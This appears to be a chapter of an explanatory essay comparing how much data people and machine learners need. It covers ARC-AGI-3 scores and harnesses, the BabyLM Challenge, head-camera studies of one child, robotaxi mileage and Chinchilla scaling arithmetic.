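All the machine learners so far started with random parameters or hand-built knowledge. A pre-trained language model is a better comparison because it starts with more knowledge of the world than any person has. Han and McClelland (2025), in *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don’t*, taught 72 people and three language models the same invented ranking of five famous Americans by skill at chess. They repeatedly presented eight true-or-false sentences, each about two neighbours in the ranking, with the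 correct answers.

The models learned in two ways. With fine-tuning, gradient descent changed some of their parameters after each repetition. With in-context learning, the sentences and answers stayed in the input. Afterwards, the people and the models had to judge all possible pairs in both orders, including pairs that had never appeared together.

| Learner | Repetitions to pass 90% on the eight sentences | Accuracy on all pairs afterwards |
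|---|---|---|
| People | about 10 | 86–90% |
| Fine-tuned models | 35 | 73–79% |
| Models learning in context | 2 | higher than fine-tuned, lower than people |

Fine-tuning took 3.5 times as many repetitions as people needed, a much smaller gap than the factor of 100,000 in the raw word counts. When the models learned in context, they needed a fifth as many repetitions as people. These ratios are rough, because a different step size might have made fine-tuning faster and the accuracy figure for people leaves out the 18 who never learned the sentences well enough.

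The learners differed more in what they could do with the facts. The fine-tuned models remembered every sentence perfectly, but they did no better than chance when the two names appeared in the opposite order. If $T$ is "use the fact in either direction", then $n$ for fine-tuning was more than the 75 repetitions the models got, and possibly no number would be enough.

Many people had turned the separate sentences into a single ranked list without being told to, and they scored about ten percentage points higher than those who had not. When Han and McClelland put the finished ranking into one model's input as a single line, the model answered almost perfectly, so it could use a good summary but had not written one itself. All three models were open models from 2023 and 2024 with about 70 billion parameters. Newer models do write such summaries.

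### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) designed *ARC-AGI-3* to measure how much experience a learner needs in surroundings it has never seen. It has 135 small games played on a grid of coloured squares, and the Foundation keeps most of the games secret. A player can press a few keys or click on a square, and has to work out what these actions do and how to win. The designers made the games depend only on knowledge that nearly everyone has, such as that objects persist, that things fall and bounce, and that some things pursue goals. They used no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and avoided resemblances to existing games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two of them solved every level.

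If a typical person who completes a level needs $h$ moves and the model needs $a$, the model's score for that level is

$$S = \left( \frac{h}{a} \right)^2$$

up to a cap slightly above the human level. A model that takes twice as many moves as the person gets 25 per cent, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1 per cent. But in official tests the run stops once the model has used five times the human number, so a completed level is worth at least 4 per cent. A total below 1 per cent therefore means that the model failed nearly all the levels, and gives no idea of how much practice it would have needed to pass them.

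When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.50 per cent. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* lists two later models at 0.43 and 0.18 per cent. By 24 July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.16 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). On 3 September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in one test harness and 99.9 per cent in another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

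A harness is the software that passes the game to the model and sends the model's moves back. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness also kept Astra's hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and condensed the history when it grew too long. With that memory, Astra scored 96.7 per cent even at a setting with no extra reasoning.

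OpenAI (2026), in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, had already shown how much memory matters. The score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent on the public games once it could keep its reasoning and condense its history. Before that, it had to work out the game again at every move from a record of past moves and its own brief notes. According to The Decoder, François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, accepts general settings that any customer can use but rules out harnesses made for these games.

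The Standard score is better for comparing Astra with other models. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrects a popular comparison, which the outlet had itself printed, between Astra's 99.9 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7 per cent. The Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, because people remember what they were thinking one move ago.

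Under those conditions, Astra at its highest reasoning setting used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. It turned each game into a compact private notation of objects, rules and planned moves, much as the more successful people in Han and McClelland's experiment turned separate sentences into a list. Once a model has worked out a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person, although ARC Prize had expected models to need much more exploration than people even when they succeeded.

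The baseline is also harder to match than it sounds. It counts only the people who completed a level. OpenAI estimates from the public game records that the average tester would score 48 per cent, equivalent to finishing every level with 44 per cent more moves than the baseline.

So a trained model can now learn the rules of a small, unfamiliar world from no more experience than a person needs. But the test equalizes only the number of moves. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that the score ignores computation between moves. Astra's 99.9 per cent run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each, while ARC Prize paid human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus a $5 bonus for each one they completed. The test also doesn't equalize what the players had seen before. Companies could train on large numbers of similar games they generate themselves, and the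 Foundation believes something like this happened with its earlier puzzles. In one of them, Google's Gemini 3 used the right colour names for the numbers, though it hadn't been given the colour code.

Each game also has a definite end, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence.

### The price of one more skill

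Patel's evidence that trained models still learn slowly comes from paid work rather than games. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, he writes that models need hundreds of experts per skill and hundreds to thousands of attempts per task. He compares this to a student who needs decades' worth of courses, with hundreds of professors teaching at once, to learn how to tidy up a Word document.

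Part of the reason for so many attempts is that a pass or a fail carries little information. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand tries, the result of one try conveys, on average,

$$0.001 \log_2 \frac{1}{0.001} + 0.999 \log_2 \frac{1}{0.999} \approx 0.011 \text{ bits}$$

A thousand attempts then yield about 11 bits of information. A student whose teacher says "you forgot to carry the one" may learn as much from a single mistake. This limit comes from pass-or-fail rewards, and it would also apply to a person who got no other feedback. Companies partly avoid it by paying experts to write worked examples and explain their reasoning, which is one use for Patel's hundreds of experts.

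Patel's account and Astra's results can both be right, because they concern different kinds of learning. Astra learned each game in context, with feedback after every move, and could write down the rules in a few lines of notes. Post-training changes the model's parameters so that a skill lasts and works for every customer. In Han and McClelland's experiment, models learned faster than people in context but more slowly through parameter changes, even from the same eight sentences. Much professional skill, such as judging whether a contract is good enough to sign, is also hard to write down in a few lines.

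Patel gives no source for his counts, and they may also reflect a higher standard. A company selling to millions of users wants a very low error rate, so $e$ is much smaller than it is for a new employee.

He also cites how quickly the makers of open models catch up, which by one estimate takes about four months. A rival can collect a leading model's answers through its public interface and train on them, but it can't get the leader's training tricks that way. He argues that if those tricks were driving progress, catching up would take longer. That is plausible, but tricks also spread when researchers publish methods or change employers.

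His robotics example compares people and networks on more equal terms. A person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, whereas networks trained on millions of hours of recorded demonstrations still can't do complex, open-ended work with such machines. Both control the same arm, so clumsy hardware can't explain the difference. But the person has spent a lifetime using her own arms, so those hours are only the last part of her practice.

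### A teenager and a robotaxi

The same is true of Patel's teenager with 20 hours of driving practice, but in this case we have enough figures to work out how much the earlier experience matters. Waymo's robotaxis have driven about 200 million miles on public roads, and Tesla's driving software has driven about 10 billion under customers' supervision. At an assumed average of 25 miles an hour, that is 8 million hours for Waymo and 400 million for Tesla.

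Before learning to drive, the teenager had spent about 90,000 hours awake over 16 years. Few of those hours were in a car, but she had learned to judge distances, predict where a ball will roll, and guess what a pedestrian is about to do.

The comparison also has to allow for the size of the network, because the network must fit into the car's computer, and a small network may need more data than a large one to perform equally well. Tesla's Hardware 4 has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 32 billion parameters at half a byte each, while the brain has over a hundred trillion connections. Nobody knows how much driving data a brain-sized network would save, so the last row below assumes that it would need a tenth as much.

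| What the comparison allows for | Waymo's hours relative to the teenager's | Tesla's hours relative to the teenager's |
|---|---|---|
| Only the 20 hours of practice | 400,000 times | 20 million times |
| The 16 earlier years as well | 90 times | 4,400 times |
| A tenfold saving from a larger network too | 9 times | 440 times |

Patel says that a gap of three to four orders of magnitude remains after counting the 16 years. Tesla's mileage gives a gap in that range, but Waymo's gives slightly less than two orders of magnitude. Both companies have probably driven much further than they needed to match a new driver, because they want a much better safety record than a 16-year-old's, and they may not have used every mile for training. But Waymo also trains its software on billions of simulated miles, which have to be included if imagined play counts as training. Every billion miles comes to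 40 million hours, or over 400 childhoods.

Byrnes agrees that it is unfair to compare a teenager's few dozen hours of practice with a robotaxi's whole history. He instead imagines giving an existing general-purpose learning program a history like the teenager's, with the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, including videos and books, followed by 30 hours at the wheel. He says no program available today would then drive like a person. If one could, somebody would surely have done this already, because it would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have had to do.

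The lack of such a demonstration is evidence that the brain has a better algorithm, though weaker evidence than a failed attempt would be. Nobody may have tried because the network would be too big for a car, or because training it would cost too much for companies that can collect driving data cheaply. Byrnes rejects both explanations. A research group could test the first explanation without waiting for better car computers, by running the network in a data centre and having it steer a simulated car.

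## Training models on no more language and video than a child gets

Researchers can also compare people and machines by giving them the same amount of data rather than the same task. They train a network from random parameters on about as many words as a child hears, then test what it has learned. Breadth of knowledge then can't explain any gap that remains. Linguists have their own reason for wanting these experiments, which predates language models.

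### Can a child learn grammar from examples alone?

In the 1960s the linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children can't learn grammar only from the language they hear. For example, a child hears that "The girl is happy" becomes "Is the girl happy?" when it is turned into a question. Two rules could explain many such pairs. One moves the first "is" to the front, and the other moves the "is" of the main clause. Both rules work for short sentences, but they give different results for "The girl who is singing is happy". The first rule produces the ungrammatical "Is the girl who singing is happy?" Children learn the second rule, which produces "Is the girl who is singing happy?"

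Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) point out in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* that poverty-of-the-stimulus arguments usually concern constructions that children rarely hear. These arguments hold that if children hardly ever hear the examples that would decide between possible rules, something else must steer them towards the right one. Chomsky proposed an innate set of constraints on possible grammars, called Universal Grammar. This is a strong claim about priors, because the prior must be specific to language, not just a general preference for simple explanations.

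Language models can help test whether a learner needs Universal Grammar, because nobody builds rules of grammar into them. For a success to count, researchers have to limit the training text to about as many words as a child hears. If a model then learned the right rule, a learner could do without Universal Grammar, though children might still have it, since two learners can reach the same result in different ways. A failure would be weaker evidence, because the model might have failed for lack of vision, interaction with parents or a better learning algorithm.

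### The BabyLM Challenge

In the BabyLM Challenge, held every year since 2023, teams train a model on no more words than a child might get. The limit is 100 million words in the Strict track and 10 million in the Strict-Small track. In *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025) equate the smaller amount with what a child gets in the first two to five years of life. The organizers supply a collection of text, but since 2024 teams may use their own. Since 2025, a model may read no more than ten times its word limit, counting repeats, which usually means ten passes through the text.

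The main test of grammar, BLiMP, consists of 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, for example:

- Mary likes her bike.
- Mary like her bike.

The model passes if it gives the first sentence a higher probability than the second, so guessing scores 50 per cent. Another test, GLUE, is a set of language-understanding tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The model first trains on labelled examples of each task. EWoK, added in 2024, tests everyday knowledge by having the model choose the more plausible of two statements.

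| Learner | Words of text | BLiMP | GLUE | EWoK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | | 50% | | 50% |
| ELC-BERT, 2023 winner | 10 million | 80% | 74% | |
| ELC-BERT, 2023 winner | 100 million | 85% | 78% | |
| GPT-BERT, 2024 winner | 10 million | 81% | 77% | 55% |
| GPT-BERT, 2024 winner | 100 million | 86% | 82% | 58% |
| AMLM, 2025 winner | 10 million | 71% | | |
| Simple Diffusion, 2025 winner | 100 million | 77% | | |
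| Llama 2, largest version | about 1.5 trillion | 84% | 84% | |
| Individual people | | 89% | | |

ELC-BERT scored slightly higher than Llama 2 on BLiMP, a test of grammar, after training on a fifteen-thousandth of the text. The size of Llama 2's training set is therefore a poor guide to how much text a network needs to learn the grammar that BLiMP tests. If Llama 2 needed that much text, it needed it to learn other things.

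But ELC-BERT read its 100 million words more than 450 times, or 45 billion words in total. Bazin and colleagues cite estimates that children handle grammar much as adults do by the age of five, after hearing about 50 million words. ELC-BERT had only twice as much distinct text, but it read 900 times as many words if repeats are counted, as they are in the figures for children. That gap is still large, but it is over a hundred times smaller than in the usual comparison.

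The 2025 winners did worse on BLiMP, at least partly because they could make only ten passes over the training data. The organizers had also rewritten the test software and added tests of "human-likeness", such as whether the words a model predicts poorly are the ones that slow down human readers. Teams could win on either the language tests or human-likeness, and the models in the table won on the language tests.

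The organizers retrained GPT-BERT under the new limit for comparison. On the language tests, its best version averaged 63.0 in the Strict track, while the winning entry averaged 58.4. In the Strict-Small track, the winner scored higher, 58.3 to 57.3. The published abstract of *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) states that Strict entries beat the best earlier methods, but no Strict entry in the paper's results table did so on either score.

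*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced a new track for 2026 that mixes English, Dutch and Chinese. The results are due at a workshop in Budapest in late October. A separate contest, described in *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026), drew 18 teams, and the winner of its language-understanding track scored 61.

### What raised the scores

ELC-BERT and GPT-BERT share a design called LTG-BERT, which combines several small improvements to the standard network for processing text. Both learn partly or wholly by predicting hidden tokens in a passage from the text on both sides. GPT-BERT alternates between this and ordinary next-token prediction, and did best when it predicted hidden tokens in about seven of every eight examples.

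Networks trained to fill gaps have mostly beaten those that only predict the next token. ELC-BERT scored 80 per cent on BLiMP after training on 10 million words, whereas GPT-2, an older OpenAI next-token predictor, scored 75 per cent with 100 million. Repetition explains part of what looks like a more than tenfold reduction in data, because ELC-BERT made over 2,000 passes through the smaller collection and GPT-2 made ten through the larger one.

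Filling gaps is also an odd way to learn a language, since a listener doesn't hear the end of a sentence before the middle. Bazin and colleagues add that a model of human language should be able to produce sentences, which networks trained only to fill gaps can't readily do. GPT-BERT can, because it was also trained to predict the next word.

To find out which choices helped, Mueller, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge*, fitted a statistical model to the text scores of the 2024 entries:

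| Approach | Difference in average score |
|---|---|
| New collection of training text | +4.8 |
| New training objective | +4.5 |
| New network design | +3.5 |
| Curriculum | −3.6 |
| Built-in linguistic knowledge | −7.3 |

The effect of curricula fell just short of statistical significance. Teams chose their own methods, so these correlations could partly reflect which teams chose each method. The result in the last row is not evidence against Chomsky's view that children are born with linguistic knowledge, because the teams may have guessed wrong about which knowledge is useful.

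Mueller and colleagues also found that entries trained with more computation scored higher. The organizers limited the number of passes through the training data partly because they worried that rich groups would win simply by making more of them. In 2025, Charpentier and colleagues no longer found a strong relation between computation and score in the two text tracks.

Some teams used much larger models to improve their training text. A third of GPT-BERT's training text came from Cosmopedia, a collection of textbooks and stories generated by a language model, and other teams used GPT-4 to write stories in the vocabulary of a three- or four-year-old. This text counts toward the limit of 100 million words, but the vast amount of text that the larger model was trained on does not. Children have a similar advantage, since the people who write children's books have read far more than the children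 have.

### Sorting the text by difficulty

Parents speak more simply to a two-year-old than to a ten-year-old, and many teams have tried to imitate this with a curriculum that presents easier text first. In 2023, 13 of 31 teams used one. They ranked sentences by length, word rarity or grammatical complexity, or they enlarged the model's vocabulary step by step. Most of these attempts brought no consistent improvement, according to Warstadt and colleagues. One team systematically compared many kinds of curriculum, found none that helped consistently, and won a prize for a compelling negative result.

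Changing the model's task has looked more promising than changing the order of the text. One 2024 entry hid words from different parts of speech at different stages of training, and Mueller and colleagues encouraged others to try similar ideas. Marblestone proposes that evolution switches on different rewards at different ages. Ordering sentences by length doesn't test that proposal, but changing the task as training proceeds comes a little closer to it.

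### How much like a child is a BabyLM?

Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon doubt that the contest can reveal much about how children learn grammar, partly because of the text the models are trained on. Only about 10 per cent of GPT-BERT's training text in 2024 was speech addressed to children, and the three researchers put the share at zero for the 2025 winner in the smaller track. Much of the training text is written prose that no toddler would encounter, and there is no agreed standard for what a realistic collection should contain.

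Warstadt and colleagues had explained their choice of text in 2023. They could find fewer than 10 million words of transcribed speech addressed to children, and such speech is only part of what children hear. How much of it they hear also varies between cultures and social groups by a factor of ten or more. The organizers have since found more transcripts, and conversations with young children now make up over a quarter of the Strict collection, up from 5 per cent. That answers the complaint about the supplied text, but a team that brings its own text can still leave such speech out.

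The second objection is that a model makes ten passes through its text, whereas a child hears each sentence once. The organizers at first defended unlimited passes, arguing that people replay their memories and that gradient descent works better with repetition. They later changed their minds about how many passes to allow. Gul and colleagues accept that memory might prolong learning but consider hundreds of exposures to every input implausible. Over ten passes through 100 million words, a model still processes a billion words, about as many as ten 13-year-olds have encountered in total.

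*Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026), a report by one of the competing teams, says the BabyLM contest doesn't require a complete simulation of a child. This is a reasonable defence of using BabyLM to test training methods, but not to draw conclusions about children.

The most serious objection concerns the tests. BLiMP checks whether a model rates a correct sentence as more likely than an incorrect version of it, but people can tell that a sentence is wrong without a correct one to compare it with. BLiMP also covers constructions that turn up in almost any text, while Chomsky's poverty-of-the-stimulus argument is about rare ones. Warstadt and colleagues reply that linguists designed tests like BLiMP to reveal knowledge of grammar, and they think the high scores reflect real generalizations. Both sides can be right, since a model can learn a great deal of ordinary grammar without learning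 the rare constructions.

On those constructions, small models do badly. Bazin and colleagues report the results of several experiments:

| Training text | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 9.6 million words of conversations with children | Choosing the right rule for yes-or-no questions | 15% and 26% for two networks |
| The same | Questions like "Which article did you file without reading?" | 31% and 49% |
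| 10 million words, mostly speech | PoSH-Bench, a set of pairs on disputed constructions | 65% |
| 50 million words, mostly speech | PoSH-Bench | 69% |
| 50 million words of Wikipedia | PoSH-Bench | 57% |

The first result is especially hard to reconcile with the claim that models have refuted Chomsky, because the networks usually preferred the wrong rule for the type of question he made famous. The PoSH-Bench models also did barely better than chance on yes-or-no questions, however much text they were trained on.

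However, these networks all learned by predicting the next token. None of the surveyed experiments ran the harder tests on ELC-BERT or GPT-BERT, which do better on ordinary grammar, so we can't yet tell how much of the failure is due to the amount of text and how much to the choice of network.

One BabyLM test, the Mixed Signals Generalization Set, measured the prior itself. The model learns to sort sentences into two groups that differ in both a grammatical and a superficial feature. For example, every sentence in the first group might contain an adjective (the grammatical feature) and the word "the" (the superficial one), while no sentence in the second group contains either. The model then sorts new sentences that contain only one of the two, and its choices show which rule it learned. Scores range from −1, if it always went by the superficial feature, to 1, if it always went by grammar.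 In the 2023 results, ELC-BERT scored 0.47 and Llama 2 only 0.26, which suggests that a model can acquire a preference for grammatical rules from 100 million words. But Bazin and colleagues list a much weaker preference for ELC-BERT, 0.10 at most. The disagreement remains because the organizers dropped the test after the first year.

Bazin and colleagues also question the human score on BLiMP. The 89 per cent is how often individual people agreed with the official answers. The majority verdict of several people agreed with them 96 per cent of the time. By that standard, GPT-BERT makes more than three times as many mistakes as people.

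They conclude that the models' results don't show whether a learner needs innate knowledge of grammar. They don't accuse the organizers of claiming otherwise. Their conclusion seems right, and it would still be right if the next winner reached 89 per cent on BLiMP.

Bazin and colleagues also conclude that models and children learn in different ways, but their evidence for this is weaker. Training a model on conversations with children instead of Wikipedia often makes little difference to its score. They infer that either the model or its way of learning must be missing something that matters to children. But we don't know how much such speech matters to children. They themselves cite a study of the Tsimane, a people in Bolivia whose children hear very little speech addressed to them. And in the PoSH-Bench experiments, the models trained mostly on speech did better than those trained on Wikipedia.

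### Sixty-one hours through one child's eyes

A child also sees what people are talking about. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested how much that helps. They used 61 hours of video from a camera that a child in Australia wore on his head, on and off, between the ages of 6 and 25 months, and transcripts of what people around him said. The video covered about 1 per cent of his waking life in that period.

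The researchers trained a network to match each utterance with the video frames recorded at the same moment, by giving matching pairs similar internal codes and mismatched pairs different ones. The data had no labels showing which word went with which object. But if "ball" is often said when a ball is in view, the codes for the word and for the sight of a ball gradually become more alike.

In the test, the network got a written word, such as "ball", and had to pick the matching picture out of four. When the pictures came from the child's own videos, it was right 61.6 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. CLIP, an OpenAI network trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet, got 66.7 per cent. The network trained on the child's videos had learned from about 37,500 utterances, roughly a ten-thousandth as many examples as CLIP.

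This is impressive for so little data, but the test suited the smaller network, which had been trained on video from that child's home. Its accuracy fell to about 35 per cent when the pictures showed unfamiliar objects on a plain background. The experiment shows that a small part of one child's experience is enough for a network to begin connecting words with things, without any innate knowledge of word meanings, but not that adding the other 99 per cent would give it a two-year-old's vocabulary. The network was also given written words, whereas a child has to work out from speech where one word ends and the next begins.

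Orhan and Lake (2024) trained networks on about 200 hours of video from one child's camera, without any words, and tested them on tasks such as recognizing objects. On average, their best networks reached 70 per cent of the performance of a strong network trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million photographs. So the images a child sees contain much of what a network needs to recognize things, even though they are blurred, repetitive and mostly of the same few rooms.

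Neither experiment measured whether seeing things reduces the number of words a network needs to learn a language. BabyLM's organizers tried to find out by offering a track with 2.9 million captioned pictures. In 2024 only three teams entered, and none beat the organizers' own models. The best of the organizers' models trained with pictures averaged 65.2 on the text tests, and their best text-only model averaged 64.8, so the pictures made hardly any difference. But the pictures were photographs from the internet, and seeing those with captions is quite unlike watching someone put on your shoes while they talk about them. The models also used ready-made codes for the pictures, which a paper at the 2025 workshop argued may have limited their performance.

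### Talking back and choosing what to learn

Frank lists social interaction among the possible causes of the data gap. *Constructing language* (Rowland et al., 2025) similarly argues that children build their language by actively exploring and interacting with other people. For example, a toddler points at something and someone tells her its name. When she misunderstands something her father says, he notices and says it again more simply.

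In 2025 BabyLM tested a version of this idea. A small model could write text and get a response from a larger one, as long as it received no more than 100 million words and produced no more than 100 million. In the organizers' example, the small model continued a passage and Llama 3.1 corrected the continuation's grammar and sense. The organizers then trained the small model on the corrected text, and also trained it to favor the correction over its own attempt. The winning team had its model complete stories, which a larger model scored for readability, coherence and creativity.

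The winner averaged 54.4 on the language tests, well below the 63.0 of the best GPT-BERT trained on text alone. The organizers' example is more informative because they also trained the same GPT-2 design without a teacher. It scored 54.1 with the teacher and 55.4 without, but the corrections raised its human-likeness score from 17.1 to 20.4. For 2026 the organizers merged the track into the other two because it had drawn few entries and none had outperformed the models trained only on text.

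These results are evidence against the idea that feedback from a language model is a quick way to reduce the training data needed. They are weaker evidence about feedback from parents, because a parent and child can see the same things, and the child usually wants something when she speaks. The small model wrote only because the program told it to, and it shared no surroundings with its teacher that could show what a word referred to.

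Researchers have also let models influence what they learn from. One 2025 entry, a version of GPT-BERT, ordered its training text by how the text affected its predictions. It scored 50.3 on the language tests, below every GPT-BERT that the organizers trained on 10 million words. AMLM did better with a simpler method. It hid tokens more often if it predicted them poorly, so that it got more practice on them, and it won its track by a point over the best comparison model.

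Both models could only choose from text that somebody had already collected, whereas a child can ask why the moon is following the car and get an answer that nobody had prepared. No BabyLM entry has tested how much less language a learner needs when it can ask its own questions, which is probably the most important part of the claim.

### Grammar comes sooner than knowledge of the world

With 100 million words, models learn most of the grammar that BLiMP tests but almost none of the everyday knowledge that EWoK tests. The highest EWoK score in 2024 was GPT-BERT's 58 per cent, and most entries barely beat guessing. Many teams had first reported 60 to 70 per cent, which the organizers traced to how the software handled ties. Once it broke ties at random, most scores fell to between 50 and 60 per cent. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) suggests that EWoK is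 also noisier than BLiMP, but noise wouldn't make nearly every model score close to chance.

Mueller and colleagues suggest that the text may not contain the necessary facts, or that the networks may learn grammar more easily than facts about objects and people. The first explanation is plausible because people seldom mention what everyone can see. A child learns that a full cup spills by tipping one over. But the organizers' best model with captioned pictures scored only 53 per cent on EWoK, so pictures of the world don't supply this knowledge by themselves.

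Models on this scale also struggle to understand what speakers imply. A 2025 workshop paper tested whether models notice when somebody breaks the ordinary rules of conversation, for example by giving an irrelevant answer. Models trained on 100 million words did much worse than children.

The high GLUE scores don't by themselves show that small models can reason about what they read, because before each test the models train on labelled examples of the same task. Even the shortened version used since 2025 allows up to 10,000 of them. Without such training, the organizers' first models did no better than guessing. A child who has heard 100 million words doesn't need thousands of labelled examples to learn what a question means.

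The organizers would have liked to replace this training with a few examples in the model's input, but such in-context learning didn't work reliably in models trained on so little text. Charpentier and colleagues cite earlier research that found the circuits for in-context learning appear only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. A BabyLM model that makes all ten permitted passes through its training text reads about 1.3 billion tokens, roughly half the lower figure. So a network may need far more text to become able to learn from a few examples in its input than to learn grammar.

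That threshold comes from networks trained on ordinary text and may not apply to other training data. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich's network learned to pick up patterns in context from artificial sequences alone. If networks can learn the same ability from data other than language, learning it doesn't have to use up a child's 100 million words.

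## Reducing the data a network needs with size, repetition and computation

A large network usually learns more from each token than a small one, and the human brain has far more connections than any language model has parameters. Size alone might therefore explain much of the data gap. The Chinchilla scaling law, which we used earlier to roughly estimate a child's head start, also lets us calculate how much data a bigger network would save.

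### The saving from unlimited size

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens each. They fitted the final losses with a sum of three terms:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the extra loss from the network's finite size, and the third is the extra loss from its finite training.

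In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues reconstructed 240 of the runs from a published chart and refitted the formula. They got different constants because the original fitting program had stopped too early.

| Fit | $E$ | $A$ | $\alpha$ | $B$ | $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2,085.43 | 0.3658 |

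Suppose we start with a compute-optimal model, which has the lowest loss for the computation spent on it. Training takes about $6ND$ operations, so with a fixed budget, a network that is 1 per cent bigger must train on 1 per cent less text. At the optimum, such a small exchange leaves the loss unchanged, which means that

$$\alpha \, \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} = \beta \, \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

The size term is therefore $\beta/\alpha$ times the data term. If the network now grows without limit, the size term disappears, and the data term can grow by the same amount without changing the loss. The smaller amount of data $D'$ that gives the same loss satisfies

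$$\frac{B}{D'^{\beta}} = \left(1 + \frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right) \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{D}{D'} = \left(1 + \frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

For compute-optimal models of any size, the saving is a factor of 8.5 with the original constants and 7.1 with the refitted ones.

Take Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained to test their results, which has 70 billion parameters and read 1.4 trillion tokens. With the refitted constants, its size term is 0.081 and its data term 0.075. An infinite network could have a data term of 0.157 and the same loss, which takes about 190 billion tokens. That is 7.4 times less than Chinchilla read. (The factor isn't exactly 7.1 because Chinchilla is slightly off the refit's optimum.)

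In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel rounds this saving to tenfold and compares it with the gap between networks and people, which is a factor of thousands to millions. He concludes that people must be on a different scaling curve.

A network doesn't have to be infinite to get most of the saving. If it is $k$ times larger than the compute-optimal size, the size term shrinks by a factor of $k^{\alpha}$, and the saving is

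$$\left(1 + \frac{\beta}{\alpha}\left(1 - k^{-\alpha}\right)\right)^{1/\beta}$$

| Size relative to the compute-optimal network | Data saved, original constants | Data saved, refit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.8-fold | 1.7-fold |
| 10 times | 3.7-fold | 3.5-fold |
| 20 times | 4.5-fold | 4.1-fold |
| 100 times | 6.0-fold | 5.3-fold |
| 1,000 times | 7.3-fold | 6.3-fold |
| No limit | 8.5-fold | 7.1-fold |

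Many real models are not compute-optimal, so unlimited size can save more data. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), developers deliberately train some small models on far more than the usual 20 tokens per parameter, because a small model is cheap to run afterwards. For a network with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, the formula gives a saving of about 80-fold with the original constants and 170-fold with the refit. Most of that saving comes from undoing the decision to use a small network. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters and was trained on the same amount of text, unlimited size would cut the data needed by a factor of 6 to 11.

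### The brain as a very large network

Patel raises brain size as an objection to his own view. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, and he puts the largest models at roughly 5 trillion parameters. If a synapse is equivalent to a parameter, models 10 to 100 times larger might match human sample efficiency. According to the table, making a compute-optimal network 20 times larger would reduce the data it needs by a factor of a little over four.

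A 13-year-old has encountered 100 million words, or about 133 million tokens, which is one token for every 750,000 synapses. A compute-optimal language model is trained on 20 tokens for every parameter. If we treat the brain as a language model and its synapses as parameters, it is extremely oversized for its training data, and nobody has trained an artificial network at anywhere near that ratio.

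The Chinchilla formula predicts that even a network of unlimited size, if trained on 133 million tokens, would do only as well as a compute-optimal model trained on about a billion. That smaller model would have about 50 million parameters, and GPT-3 was trained on 300 times as much text. Teenagers obviously understand language better than a 50-million-parameter model does, so either the formula fails for networks this large relative to their training data, or the brain's advantage isn't its size.

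Synapses are also a poor match for parameters. Gwern, in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, calls the figure of 100 trillion extremely loose and says many neuroscience results suggest each synapse is worth thousands of parameters. But other evidence suggests that the brain gets much less out of its synapses than this implies. If each synapse is worth 1,000 parameters, GPT-3 has less than a hundred-thousandth of the brain's total, yet it seems to know and do more than that fraction would suggest. Children who lose half of their brain early enough can develop remarkably well, and ravens and parrots can behave very intelligently with small brains.

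Memory is even harder to reconcile with the idea that a brain is simply a large language model. According to Gwern, GPT-3 can often memorize whole pages of text after training on them once, and bigger models memorize more. People can hardly memorize a page without special techniques. If scaling up a language model produced something like a brain, larger models should memorize less, or people should be able to recite the books they read. The brain may be a very large network, but it can't be one trained the way language models usually are.

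### Why the limit may not hold

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula's constants to models trained in the usual way, on text that was never repeated. The data term therefore combines the error from the limited information in the text with the error from the limited number of gradient descent steps. Their experiments couldn't separate the two because, with fresh text, more steps always mean more data. A network can take more steps without more data by going through the same text again.

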